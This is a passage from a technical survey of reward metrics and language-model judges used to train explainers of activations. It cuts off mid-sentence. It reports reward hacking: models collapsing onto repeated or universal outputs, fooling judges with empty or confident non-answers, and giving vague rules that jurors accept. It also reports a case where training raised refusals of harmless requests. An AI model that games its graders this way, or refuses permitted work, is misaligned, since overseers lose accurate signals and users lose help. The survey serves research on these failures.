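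Training on BARTScore failed in five of the six translation directions, and in the sixth, Finnish to English, every other metric still fell slightly. From German to English, the most frequent outputs were "Mallorca!" repeated many times. Training on a variant that measures only the probability of the reference given the translation led to universal suffixes, which a model could add to a correct translation without lowering its score.

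The researchers trace the hotel reviews to the training data, which contained so many of them that the translation model could easily produce similar sentences. They suspect that BLEURT's training data had a similar bias. This explains why the model wrote about hotels, but it explains less well why the translations collapsed, because the same German and English sentence pairs were used for translation into English, where training on BLEURT did no such damage. BLEURT may be less reliable for German than for English. For BARTScore, the researchers blame the design, since a metric based on probability gives higher scores to predictable text, such as another "Mallorca!" after several repetitions.

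Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward*, found a milder form of this problem in current models. They rewarded a writing model with the average log-probability that a fine-tuned copy gave to its tokens. At any point in a text, the expected reward is a weighted average of the log-probabilities of the possible next tokens, so the model maximizes it by always choosing the most probable one. The texts became more formulaic and less varied, without collapsing into repetition. Judges still graded a 7-billion-parameter model higher than before on eight of nine measures. Adding a bonus for tokens that fine-tuning had made more probable, with less weight on tokens already near certain, raised all nine grades further.

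### Two repairs for the collapse

Yan and colleagues tried two repairs on the English-to-German model. One mixed the risk with the ordinary supervised loss, which is low when the model gives the reference translation a high probability:

L = λ · L_risk + (1 − λ) · L_supervised

With λ at 0.4 or 0.6, BLEU and BERTScore stayed about level, and the metrics trained on human ratings rose. The metrics trained on human ratings had risen even more early in the run with BLEURT alone, before the collapse, but BLEU and BERTScore had fallen. Stopping that run early might therefore also have worked, though it would have required knowing when to stop.

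The other repair was to train on BLEURT together with either BERTScore or COMET, which got rid of the repeated sentences. Training on BLEURT alone had produced outputs only as varied as a set of 96 equally common sentences (an entropy of 6.58 bits), while training on two metrics made them as varied as the human references.

The pairing with BERTScore is the better evidence because COMET and UniTE scores also improved, and neither metric was part of the reward. Training on BLEURT and COMET raised COMET and UniTE scores by about 14.5%, but COMET was part of that reward and UniTE is built on the same pretrained language model as COMET. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that comparing metrics can't reveal a flaw they all share.

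### Summaries trained on word overlap

Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, did ask people to judge the summaries. They trained a model to summarize news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, first on human-written summaries and then with ROUGE-L as the reward. ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, even if other words come between them. At each step, the model wrote one summary by sampling and another by always taking the most probable word. If the sampled summary had the higher ROUGE-L score, training made it more likely. The other summary's score served as the baseline, as the group mean does in GRPO.

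Raters who didn't know which model had written which summary then scored 100 examples from 1 to 10, with five raters for each.

| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L reward | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both losses mixed | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The model with the best ROUGE scores wrote the worst summaries. They typically ended in fragments, as in one about the racing driver Jenson Button: "Button has out-qualified. Finished ahead of Nico Rosberg at Bahrain. Lewis Hamilton has." This summary had a ROUGE-1 score of 50.00, compared with 41.58 for the supervised model's. It is also false, because Button never started the race. According to the reference summary, it was Hamilton who out-qualified Rosberg and finished ahead of him. The false summary still scored well because it contains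 most of the right words, and ROUGE measures word overlap with the reference.

Mixing in the supervised loss fixed the prose, but this summary was still false. The mixed model wrote that Button "was his team mate in the 11 races in Bahrain". The raters scored readability and relevance, so the improvement in the table isn't evidence that the summaries became more accurate.

Later work changed the reward. *Multi-Reward Reinforced Summarization with Saliency and Entailment* (2018) added one reward for covering the important content and another for following logically from the reference text. Combining these with ROUGE gave better automatic scores than using ROUGE alone. Human raters also liked the results, but they compared them with an older supervised model, so their ratings don't show that the added rewards helped. *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models*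 (2019) argues that using ROUGE as both reward and evaluation probably amplifies its weaknesses, and reports that raters judged summaries more relevant after training with other rewards.

Training on ROUGE doesn't always do this kind of damage. In the medical exam experiment by Pappone and colleagues, the judges rated the explanations slightly higher when ROUGE was used, perhaps because the model already wrote fluently and ROUGE was only one of several rewards.

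### Captions trained on similarity to the image

The captioning experiment in *Fine-grained Image Captioning with CLIP Reward* (2022) is closer to the problem of explaining activations, because its reward used no reference text. CLIP is a pair of encoders, one for images and one for text, trained to give an image and its caption similar embeddings. The reward was

CLIP-S = 2.5 × max(cos(image, caption), 0)

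Reference captions tend to mention only the most obvious objects, so a model trained to match them leaves out details that would distinguish one image from another. The researchers therefore tried the CLIP reward and compared it with CIDEr, which measures overlap with reference captions. The last column of the table shows the share of captions for which a search model ranked the right image first.

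| Reward | CLIP-S | CIDEr | Right image first |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (supervised only) | 0.758 | 110.3 | 21.8% |
| CIDEr | 0.759 | 124.9 | 20.9% |
| CLIP-S | 0.860 | 11.2 | 42.5% |
| CLIP-S and grammar | 0.793 | 71.0 | 35.8% |

When CLIP-S was the only reward, the captions contained more detail but degenerated towards the end. One, about planes at an airport, ends with "fog outside a terminal window motion position area motionn". CLIP was trained to match captions to images, not to write sentences, so a caption with stray words could still score well if those words moved its embedding closer to the image's.

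The search results may overstate the quality of captions from the model trained on CLIP-S. Those captions led to the right image more often than human captions, which did so only 29.5% of the time, but the search model was also a version of CLIP and may have responded to the same stray words. Better evidence comes from lists of background details that people wrote for a separate set of images. Captions from the model trained on CLIP-S contained 20.8% of the listed words, compared with 13.1% for the model trained on CIDEr. Some of the added detail was therefore probably real, although long captions have an advantage on this test.

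To repair the grammar, the researchers corrupted reference captions by repeating, removing, inserting, swapping or shuffling words. They retrained CLIP's text encoder, together with a small added network, to tell the corrupted captions from the originals. The new reward was 2 × CLIP-S + g, where g is the estimated probability that the caption is grammatical. This reward largely stopped the degeneration, but it also removed about two-thirds of the gain in CLIP-S over the supervised model, which suggests that much of the gain had come from ungrammatical text.

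Human annotators preferred captions from the model trained on both rewards to captions from the model trained on CIDEr, by 51.0% to 30.8%, and the rest were ties. The margin over the supervised model was only 49.0% to 41.8%, on 50 images. The annotators didn't rate captions from the model trained on CLIP-S alone, so it is unknown how much the bad grammar would have bothered them.

### Choosing outputs by a metric

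A metric can distort results even when the generator isn't trained on it. In minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding, a model writes many candidate translations, and a metric scores each one against all the others as if they were references. The system outputs the candidate with the highest average score. A simpler method scores each candidate with a metric that needs no reference and picks the one with the best score.

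In *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024) had Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro write 128 candidate translations of each sentence, used a metric to choose one, and compared it with the model's default translation. When they chose with the metric MetricX, the average MetricX error score over 14 language pairs fell from 1.58 to 0.66. The average score from XCOMET-XXL, another neural metric, also improved, from 82.3 to 85.5, but the average score from chrF, which counts matching character sequences, fell from 57.2 to 50.3.

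This could mean that the translations got better in ways that chrF can't measure, or that the neural metrics had the same bias. Human raters marked the errors in 400 passages for each of six language pairs. Choosing by a single metric didn't generally improve on the default translation. In some cases, such as MetricX for Chinese to English, the chosen translations were significantly worse, even though other neural metrics rated them significantly better. Only one person rated each translation, but the same person rated every version of a passage.

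In one example, a customer asks whether an order has shipped, and the seller answers that it hasn't but can go out in the afternoon. MetricX and XCOMET-XXL both selected a translation in which the seller says the item is out of stock. The translation reads well, but the rater marked a serious accuracy error. Kovacs and colleagues point out that during MBR decoding, MetricX compares each candidate only with the other candidates, not with the source, so a fluent mistake that many candidates make will score well.

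Studies from 2022 and 2023 had found that raters did prefer translations chosen this way. Kovacs and colleagues suspect that those gains came from fluency and style. Modern language models are fluent by default, so the metric has little left to improve, but its errors about accuracy still do harm. If that is right, a metric that once helped can become harmful as the generator improves, even if the metric itself stays the same. Choosing translations by their average rank across several metrics did beat the default translation.

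Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, call this problem metric interference. When they used COMET to choose English-to-Chinese translations, COMET scores rose by more than a point while BLEU scores fell by about four. COMET and chrF still agreed on whether the translation had improved or worsened for about 63% of sentences. They found a similar distortion when they compared COMET with human scores.

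Language-model judges were affected too. Using one called Prometheus 2 to choose Chinese-to-English translations raised the average grade it gave them from 3.54 to 4.06 but lowered their COMET score from 81.6 to 80.8.

Using a metric to select training data did less damage. Pombal and colleagues trained a small model on the 80,000 examples, out of 10 million, that a metric related to COMET scored highest. The model scored better on all nine metrics, including BLEU and chrF, than one trained on random examples. But the metric used to select the data, and metrics related to it, still overstated the improvement, which made it hard to tell which metric had selected the best data.

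### Systems tuned to metrics in the WMT evaluations

The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) compares translation systems every year. Pombal and colleagues report that in 2024, a system that used COMET for MBR decoding came first in all 11 language pairs according to automatic metrics, but not according to human raters.

The next year, *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) warned that its automatic scores might favor systems that choose outputs by a metric, and that human ratings would replace them. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that a system called Shy-hunyuan-MT ranked first in the automatic rankings for all but one language pair, but human raters scored it considerably lower than the top systems. It was still a good system, and the best in the category for smaller, openly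 released models. The gap alone doesn't show how much was due to tuning and how much to other biases in the metrics.

WMT (2026) announced plans to have people rate every 2026 submission except obviously broken ones, and to publish no preliminary automatic ranking. Individual studies have also become more careful. For example, *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* (2025) uses one metric to choose outputs and five others to evaluate them, along with human raters for one language pair.

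### Recent training on BLEURT

Choosing among candidates limits how far a metric can distort the output. With 128 candidates, no text can become more than 128 times as likely. If the model writes a universal translation once in a million attempts, the chance that the system outputs it is at most about 1 in 7,800. Training has no such limit, because each update changes what the model writes next.

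Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus Group Relative Policy Optimization for Text Generation*, trained models to produce directly what MBR decoding would have chosen. They used GRPO, and the reward for each output was its average BLEURT score against the whole group:

R(yᵢ) = (1/G) Σⱼ BLEURT(yᵢ, yⱼ)

The models were trained without references or a KL penalty. The translation runs went from English into Japanese, Chinese and German, including the two directions in which BLEURT had failed badly in 2023. That failure did not recur. The trained models often matched or beat MBR decoding while generating only one output per input. In summarization, ROUGE scores mostly held steady or rose, except in some of the smallest models.

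The reward does not prevent universal translations, because a text that scores highly against any reference also scores highly against the rest of the group. The outcome probably differed because training started from general language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, which may never have written a universal translation for training to reinforce. Ichihara and colleagues used COMET only for evaluation. It would have revealed a full collapse, as it did in 2023, but might not reveal milder inflation because it correlates strongly with BLEURT.

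### Which failures carry over to explanations of activations

If the scorer compares texts or is a judge, the explainer could give the same explanation for every activation, such as a vague description of formal prose with an unfinished sentence, which fits many activations passably well. Once every explanation in a group is the same, GRPO no longer pushes the explainer away from it. A reconstructor rules out this extreme case, because if it gets the same text for every activation, it can do no better than predict the average activation every time. Universal suffixes are harder to rule out, because an informative explanation could include a stock phrase that the reconstructor ignores.

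Explainers can also produce broken text, but this failure is the easiest to notice and prevent. The summarizer and the captioner were small models that had learned to write solely from their own task's training data. Explainers start out as capable language models, although Fraser-Taliente and colleagues still got garbled explanations in some runs without a warm start. The repairs from 2017 and 2022 made the text readable again, and there is no reason to expect a warm start or a fluency reward to do more than that for explainers.

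Fluent but wrong text is likely to be the most common failure. The shipping example fails in the same way as the invented execution in the Korean passage. The situation is right and the wording is natural, but one claim is false and the scorer misses it. An explainer that already writes well is also in the position Kovacs and colleagues describe, where a scorer can improve little except accuracy, which it measures poorly.

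When the scorer used to check explanations resembles the one used for training, training should inflate both scores. Yan and colleagues found that translation metrics built on the same pretrained model tended to move together, and two judges built on the same language model might well do the same. Human raters eventually exposed the inflation in translation, but people can check only an explanation's claims about the source text, so an inflated score for faithfulness to the activation could go unnoticed for much longer.

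## Language models as graders of explanations

Language models can catch false claims that barely affect an embedding similarity score, such as the invented execution in the Korean example. Researchers use them as scorers in two ways. As a judge, the model grades the explanation against a reference explanation or a rubric (a written list of criteria). As a simulator, the model uses the explanation to predict something measurable, such as where a feature will activate or what the target model will do, and the explanation is scored by how accurate the prediction is.

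### Simulation scores

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, introduced simulation scoring at OpenAI. GPT-4 wrote a short explanation for each neuron in GPT-2. In a separate step, it received only the explanation and some text, and predicted the neuron's activation at each token on a scale from 0 to 10. The prediction âₜ for token t is an average of these numbers, weighted by the probability Pₜ(k) that the simulator gives to each number k:

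âₜ = Σₖ k · Pₜ(k)

The simulation score is the correlation between the predicted and the real activations:

score = Σₜ (aₜ − ā)(âₜ − m) / √( Σₜ (aₜ − ā)² · Σₜ (âₜ − m)² )

Here aₜ is the real activation, and ā and m are the averages of the real and predicted activations. A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly with the real activations, and a score near 0 means they are unrelated. Predictions that are all exactly half the real activations also score 1.

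OpenAI published explanations for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2. The vast majority scored poorly, but more than 1,000 scored at least 0.8. OpenAI warned that even a high-scoring explanation describes only a correlation, so it might fail on unfamiliar kinds of text.

In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) made simulation efficient enough to choose among many candidate explanations. They fine-tuned a model with 8 billion parameters as the simulator, sampled 25 explanations for each neuron in Llama 3.1 8B, and kept the one with the highest score. For one neuron, an explanation about technical information and official documents scored 0.01, while a list of word fragments such as "stab", "LAB" and "CAB" scored 0.86. The first explanation barely indicates which tokens activate the neuron, so a simulator can't use it to predict the real activations accurately.

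On 100 neurons, the selected explanations scored 0.61 on average, compared with 0.55 for explanations by a human expert. The expert could also check the scores and revise, but tried only about three descriptions per neuron. A second simulator, which Choi and colleagues prompted but did not fine-tune, also scored the automated explanations higher, at 0.38 compared with 0.34 for the expert's. Choosing the best of 25 explanations inflated the scores only slightly, as they averaged 0.04 lower on fresh text.

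### Labels that are too broad

Simulation scores are much worse at catching labels that are too broad. The research group EleutherAI discussed this problem in 2024, using the example of a feature that activates on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word 'stop'" is too broad for this feature, and "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow.

The test texts determine how much each mistake lowers the score. Choi and colleagues tested each explanation on the 20 excerpts that activated the neuron most, plus five random ones. Suppose each excerpt has 40 tokens, and each of the top 20 contains one "stop" that activates the feature fully, half of them after "don't" and half after "won't". None of the random excerpts contains the word. If the simulator follows each label exactly, the middle column shows the resulting scores. The last column shows the scores after adding 20 excerpts with other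 uses of "stop", such as "bus stop".

| Label | Top and random excerpts | With other uses of "stop" |
|---|---|---|
| "stop" after "don't" or "won't" | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| "stop" | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| "stop" after "don't" | 0.70 | 0.71 |

On a typical test set, the broad label scores as well as the correct one because no test example distinguishes them. Training an explainer on these scores would not reward it for adding the missing detail, and would somewhat favor leaving out any uncertain detail.

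The random excerpts are meant to penalize broad labels, but they penalize only very broad ones. EleutherAI proposed testing labels on texts that activate similar features, which would be more likely to include a "bus stop". It also had a language model write ten new texts that fit each label, then checked whether the feature activated on them. A significant fraction of labels failed this test. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* had already raised the issue in 2023 by testing whether neurons in GPT-2 XL activate on all and only the texts that fit OpenAI's explanations. Choi and colleagues cite it as evidence that such explanations are often imprecise.

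Cost also matters because reinforcement learning needs a score for every explanation the explainer writes. EleutherAI estimated in 2024 that simulation with Claude 3.5 Sonnet would cost $96,000 per million features. Asking the same model which of several texts fit the label would cost about $2,500, and the resulting scores correlated reasonably well with simulation scores (0.61).

### A judge and a simulator on the same explanations

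Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, used both kinds of scorer on the same labels. They trained explainers on three tasks:

- describing what activates a feature, given only the feature's direction;
- predicting how the target model's output changes when part of its internal state is replaced with the state from another input;
- predicting how the target model's answer to a multiple-choice question changes when a hint is removed.

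The training was supervised, and the target model stayed fixed. An explainer usually did best when it started as a copy of the model it was explaining.

For the first task, the references were labels from Neuronpedia. The judge, GPT-4.1 mini, rated how well each new label matched the reference from 1 to 5, and the researchers converted these ratings to a scale from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25. They instructed the judge to choose 5 if it was unsure between 4 and 5. In one of the prompt's examples, "jazz musicians and concerts" received a 4 when the reference was "music", so even a clearly narrower label could get 0.75.

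The paper reports 81.25% agreement between the judge and human judgment, which overstates how often they made the same choice. One person looked at 100 pairs of labels and decided which label in each pair matched its reference better, or whether they were equally good. The judge made the same choice in 64 pairs and the opposite choice in 3. The remaining agreement is partial credit for near misses, such as when the person saw a tie and the judge's scores differed by 0.25. The check did not test whether the references were right.

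The simulator scored the same labels by how well they predicted activations. The table shows some of the results, with both scores multiplied by 100.

| Source of the label | Judge | Simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained to explain itself | 76.2 | 45.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, trained the same way | 77.1 | 42.7 |
| Reference of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 33.7 |
| Untrained Llama 3.1 8B, best of five attempts | 40.1 | 36.4 |
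| The reference itself | 100 | 43.3 |

The judge scores labels borrowed from a similar feature much higher than the untrained model's labels, while the simulator scores the untrained model's labels slightly higher. The trained explainer's labels predict activations slightly better than the references do, so training against a judge that rewards similarity to the references would eventually make the predictions worse.

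Li, Guo and colleagues then examined 100 labels that the judge had scored 0. Only about 27% were plain mistakes by the explainer. In 43.5% of cases the reference was poor, in 11% the judge was wrong, and in the rest the feature activated too rarely to describe well. For example, one feature activates on phrases like "rather than" and "not". The explainer correctly described it as marking comparisons or contrasts, but the reference was about technical terms for computational processes, so the judge gave the label a 0.

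These errors all make the explainer look worse than it is. The audit didn't cover high scores, so we don't know how many false labels received one. That number matters more for reinforcement learning, because training reinforces those labels.

The other two tasks don't need a judge, because the researchers can run the experiment and observe the outcome. But predicting the outcome doesn't necessarily require reading the internal state. On the replacement task, a Qwen model explaining itself gave exactly the right answer 64.0% of the time. A version that never received the replacement activation did so 59.9% of the time, mostly by working from the prompt text.

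### Training explanations to predict behavior

*Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) uses prediction as a reward for reinforcement learning. The model writes explanations of its own behavior, not its activations, and the reward measures whether the explanation and the behavior are consistent.

In their first experiment, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct learned to imitate 100 biased coins, each with a name and its own probability of heads. For half of the coins, the model saw only sequences of flips and never the probability. The researchers then asked it to state the probability p for 40 of these coins, and compared the answer with h heads and t tails that the model itself had produced:

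reward = [h · ln p + t · ln(1 − p)] / (h + t)

This reward is highest when p equals the actual share of heads. If the model produces 90 heads in 100 flips, an answer of 0.9 scores −0.33 and a noncommittal 0.5 scores −0.69. Before training, the stated probabilities for the 40 coins were less accurate than giving the average for every coin (an R² of −0.23, where 1 is perfect). After training, R² was 0.65, and it was 0.64 for ten coins left out of training.

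The second experiment used eight jurors instead of such a formula, all copies of the same Llama model with different instructions. Four favored a particular school of ethics and four rejected one. The model being trained described in two or three sentences how it handles a category of requests, such as those about privacy, and separately answered a request from that category. The jurors then judged whether the answer followed the stated rule. Each juror's score was its probability of "yes" divided by its combined probability of "yes" and "no", and the reward was the average of the eight scores.

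Pres and colleagues found that, without safeguards, the model tended to game the jurors by giving the same rule for everything, such as "be safe", which fits almost any answer if the juror interprets it generously. They responded by asking for specific, testable criteria and using separate categories with little overlap. The conflicting jurors were another safeguard, since a loose rule should divide them. The jurors were also supposed to reject any rule irrelevant to the request.

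The rules became more specific, but the added detail wasn't always useful. One user asked for a company policy giving an AI assistant ultimate control over which projects to prioritize. After training, the model's rule for requests about AI identity and human control was that it wouldn't give instructions for credit card hacking, suicide or physical harm. The model wrote the policy, and all eight jurors correctly found that it had followed its rule, since the rule had nothing to do with the request. The rule opened by naming the right category, which may have been enough to make it look relevant.

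To test each rule, Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, wrote new requests that the target model should refuse or accept if the rule was accurate. The target model refused 92% of the requests it was expected to refuse, up from 36%, and still accepted 99% of those it was expected to accept. Some of this gain may come from rules that had narrowed to extreme cases. One test request asked for help engineering a deadly virus, which almost any safety-trained model would refuse.

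A better test used 400 borderline requests that Gemini had written without seeing the rules. Gemini predicted the model's response to each, with and without the rule. The researchers report the gain as a share of the largest gain possible:

gain = (accuracy with the rule − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

This rose from −0.09 to 0.81. Gemini was right about 73% of the time without a rule, so its accuracy with a rule must have risen from about 71% to 95%. The new rules were therefore much more informative, although some of what they conveyed may simply have been that the model answers yes to nearly everything except extreme cases.

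A model learned little from the method when its behavior varied little. Qwen3-8B accepted almost every request in the training data, so vague and specific rules both fitted its behavior, and the reward did little to favor the specific ones.

### Changing the behavior to fit the explanation

A consistency score can also rise because the model's behavior has changed to match its explanation. Suppose a model's explanation is that it refuses every request containing the word "bomb". If the model then learns to do that, the explanation becomes accurate but the behavior gets worse. A model that refuses every request, and whose explanation is that it does so, is also perfectly consistent.

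Pres and colleagues tried this direction deliberately, to make models follow their own principles. They added a reward for engaging with requests that the rule didn't forbid, and kept some ordinary instruction-following training. The model's failure rate on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, fell from 15% to 0.5%, but its refusal rate on harmless requests rose from 1% to 10%.

But the explanations didn't become more useful. Gemini's accuracy at predicting the model without the rule rose from 73.0% to 78.5%, because the model now behaved more like a typical cautious assistant. Reading the rule lowered that accuracy to about 72%, a gain of −0.29. The consistency score had risen, so it would not have revealed this problem on its own.

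Explainers of activations usually avoid this problem because the target model is frozen. It arises when the same weights produce both the explanation and the behavior, because training one can change the other. Pres and colleagues therefore penalized changes in behavior even when they wanted to train only the explanations. The problem would also arise if a developer later trained the target model to score well on its explanations. Pres and colleagues point out that such training could also discourage effective strategies that are hard to put into words.

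### Errors that judges make

The most basic mistake a grader can make is to accept an answer with no content. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, noticed this when a training run collapsed. The model had stopped solving problems and was writing only a few words announcing that a solution would follow, which the judge marked as correct. They then tested ten empty answers, including single punctuation marks, on a range of judges that had the correct answer for comparison. On one set of general questions, Llama 3 70B accepted the empty answers 66% of the time on average, GPT-4o 10%, and Claude 4 and OpenAI's o1 less than 1%.

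Retraining a judge on 20,000 examples of empty openings, labeled as wrong, brought the rate at which it accepted them close to zero without hurting its agreement with people on ordinary answers. Larger judges were often more vulnerable than medium-sized ones, and a majority vote over several verdicts didn't reliably help.

Newer judges are better at rejecting empty answers, but some still accept certain ones. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested one Qwen model from 2026 that rejected nearly every kind of empty answer but accepted one symbol on 85% of math problems. Another Qwen model from the same year accepted no kind of empty answer more than 1.5% of the time.

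A confident tone can also be enough for a judge to accept a response that contains no answer. One small judge in the same study did so on 61% of problems when the response was only an assurance that advanced methods had confirmed the answer, and on 90% when it was only a claim that known theorems would prove it.

There is less evidence on length here. *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that weaker judges may accept very long wrong answers, but doesn't measure how often this happens. The clearest case is still the reward model in the PrefBERT study, which drove answers to the maximum length.

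Judges may also prefer text in their own style, or answers they would have given. Pres and colleagues asked their jurors whether a response followed the rule, but found it hard to keep them from judging whether it was good or safe by their own preferences. Each juror was a copy of the model in training, so the jurors may have shared that model's preferences, but the study didn't measure this effect separately.

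Most of these tests used questions with a definite answer. Explanations are also harder to judge because a claim can be too vague to be wrong. "The text describes a tense situation in a hierarchical society" is true of the Korean passage and many others. Suppose an explanation makes four specific claims, one of them false, and the judge's grade is the share of claims that the passage supports. Replacing the false claim with this sentence raises the grade from 75% to 100%, although the explainer has learned nothing more about the activation. If the same kind of judge is used to count false claims in an evaluation, vagueness would look like improvement there too. A score based on a simulator would increase little from the vague sentence, because the sentence hardly helps the simulator predict anything.

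### How training finds the errors

Even a fairly accurate judge will accept something false if it sees enough attempts. Suppose the explainer doesn't understand an activation and writes 16 false explanations, and the judge wrongly accepts 5% of false explanations. If the errors are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one is

1 − 0.95¹⁶ ≈ 0.56

So GRPO reinforces a false explanation in more than half of such groups. If the judge accepts exactly one explanation and gives it a reward of 1, that explanation's advantage is 3.87, and each of the others gets −0.26. If the judge also accepted eight true explanations in the group, the false one's advantage would be only 0.88.

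If grading errors are random, they do limited damage because they mostly average out over many updates, like random noise in similarity scores. Grading each explanation twice and requiring both grades to be positive would also reduce the chance of a mistake from 56% to about 4%.

Suppose instead that the judge accepts every false explanation with a certain kind of vague wording and rejects all other false explanations. If 5% of the explainer's false explanations have this wording, the judge's error rate is still 5%, and the chance for the first group is still 56%. But now every mistake reinforces the same habit. Once 20% of the false explanations have the wording, the chance is 97%. When all of them have it, the judge accepts every false explanation, even though the judge hasn't changed. The 5% error rate was correct only for the explainer before training. Grading twice doesn't help, because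 the judge makes the same mistake both times.

Judge errors that depend on the activation rather than the wording are less dangerous. If the judge accepts any explanation for 5% of activations, all the explanations sampled for each of those activations get the same reward, and GRPO learns nothing from them.

Lyu and colleagues tested which errors training finds first. They trained a small model on math problems with seven different judges, using GRPO with 256 answers per step. A pattern's exposure is the number of rewarded answers it should produce per step:

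exposure = 256 × (how often the model writes it) × (how often the judge accepts it)

A pattern that makes up 1% of answers and that the judge accepts 60% of the time has an exposure of about 1.5. A pattern that makes up 4% of answers and that the judge accepts 30% of the time has an exposure of about 3.1, so the model should find it first in training. In all 12 main runs where the model exploited the judge, it first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure. That pattern was also the one the judge accepted most often in only six of those runs. In some runs, a pattern with a higher acceptance rate took over later.

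The judges' accuracy on the model's normal answers did not show how exploitable they were. Six judges graded 93% to 99% of these answers correctly. One with 98% accuracy led to exploitation in all three runs on hard problems, compared with one of three runs for a related judge with 93% accuracy.

Exploitation also happened only on hard problems, where the model rarely earned a reward legitimately and a trick the grader accepted got about 2.6 times the advantage it would have got on easy problems. For an explainer, the hard problems would be the activations it can't yet interpret.

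Lyu and colleagues had to plant the empty answers in the model's earlier training, because it almost never wrote them on its own. Only 19 of 174,760 answers from the original model matched any of the patterns, and runs without planted examples showed no exploitation in 300 steps. A fluent explainer is just as unlikely to start writing single punctuation marks, but it writes vague claims and overly broad labels from the beginning. Even a judge that accepts these only occasionally could therefore give them high exposure.

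## Rewarding an explanation for letting a second model rebuild the activation

A vague claim that fits thousands of passages can satisfy a judge, but it contains little information that a reconstructor can use to rebuild the activation. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) rewards the explainer according to the reconstructor's accuracy. Chalnev and researchers at Anthropic arrived at this idea independently, in March and May 2026 respectively.

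### From an activation to text and back

An NLA consists of two models that both start as copies of the target model. One of them, the verbalizer, writes the explanation. Its fixed prompt asks for a description of a vector, with a placeholder token where the vector belongs. A language model normally begins by looking up a vector for each token, called its embedding. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replace the placeholder's embedding with the activation, so the activation enters at the verbalizer's first layer, although it came from about two-thirds of the way through the target model.

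Before inserting the activation, the researchers scale it to a fixed length. For open models, this length is much greater than that of a typical embedding. They suspect that a long vector passes through the early layers almost unchanged until it reaches layers that can interpret it.

The reconstructor is a copy of the target model that stops at the layer the activation came from. It processes the explanation inside another fixed prompt, and its internal state at the last token is a vector the same size as the activation. Because this vector comes from processing an explanation rather than the original passage, a learned affine map, which multiplies the vector by a matrix and adds another vector, converts it into a reconstruction of the activation.

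For the Korean passage, the verbalizer receives the activation at "Annals of the Jos" but not the passage itself. The reconstructor receives only the verbalizer's explanation, so anything it gets right about this activation in particular must have come from that explanation.

### The warm start and its lasting effects

Copies of the target model can't do this without further training. The verbalizer has never been given an activation in place of an embedding, so it writes nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore start with supervised training on descriptions written by Claude Opus 4.5, like the one of the Korean passage. The verbalizer learns to produce the description from the activation, and the reconstructor learns to do the reverse.

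They acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases. After reinforcement learning, the explanations still follow Claude's format of short paragraphs with bold headings. Claude's instructions also required the last item to describe the end of the text. The blog post *some observations about nla explanations* examined explanations from the NLA for Google's Gemma 3 12B and found that almost all of them had three parts: the type of document, a quotation from the surrounding text, and a description of the final token. Removing the last part increased the reconstruction error much more than removing the other two together.

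### One step of joint training

Training minimizes the average squared distance between the activation h and the reconstruction ĥ:

L = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

The average covers many activations and the explanations the verbalizer writes for them. All activations are first scaled to length 1. At each training step, the verbalizer writes several explanations for each activation in a batch, the reconstructor turns them into vectors, and both models then update on the same explanations.

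The reconstructor's update is ordinary regression. The explanations are the inputs and the activations are the correct outputs, so training can adjust the reconstructor's parameters directly to bring its predictions closer. The verbalizer affects the loss only through the text it happens to write, so it needs reinforcement learning. Its reward is the negative squared error:

r = −‖h − ĥ‖²

The verbalizer's update treats the reconstructor as a fixed scorer, even though the reconstructor is changing in the same step.

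In practice, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also apply a logarithm. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a blog post about the method, gives the reward as −ln ‖h − ĥ‖². Halving the error then raises the reward by the same amount whether the error falls from 0.40 to 0.20 or from 0.10 to 0.05. The table uses invented errors for four explanations to show how the logarithm changes their GRPO advantages.

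| Squared error | Advantage without logarithm | Advantage with logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.74 | 0.88 |
| 0.12 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| 0.14 | 0.41 | 0.26 |
| 0.40 | −1.72 | −1.69 |

The logarithm nearly doubles the gap between the best and the third-best explanation, so small differences between good reconstructions count for more. It was originally added to keep huge errors from dominating, because Gemma 3 27B has a few activations that are far longer than the rest. Scaling all activations to length 1 has since solved that problem. In informal experiments, removing the logarithm slowed training and slightly lowered some test results, but the explanations were substantially better written and more coherent at the same reconstruction quality.

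The other addition is the KL penalty, measured against the warm-started verbalizer. Only the warm start and this penalty favor readable text. The loss compares two vectors, so the text between them doesn't have to be readable, true, or even related to what the activation represents, as the garbled early runs showed.

Copying out the passage would also lower the loss. The verbalizer can't copy all of it, because explanations are limited to fewer than 500 tokens and the training passages are longer, but it does sometimes quote whole sentences.

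### A similarity score that changes during training

Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, point out that when both vectors have the same fixed length, the squared error depends only on the angle between them. For vectors of length 1,

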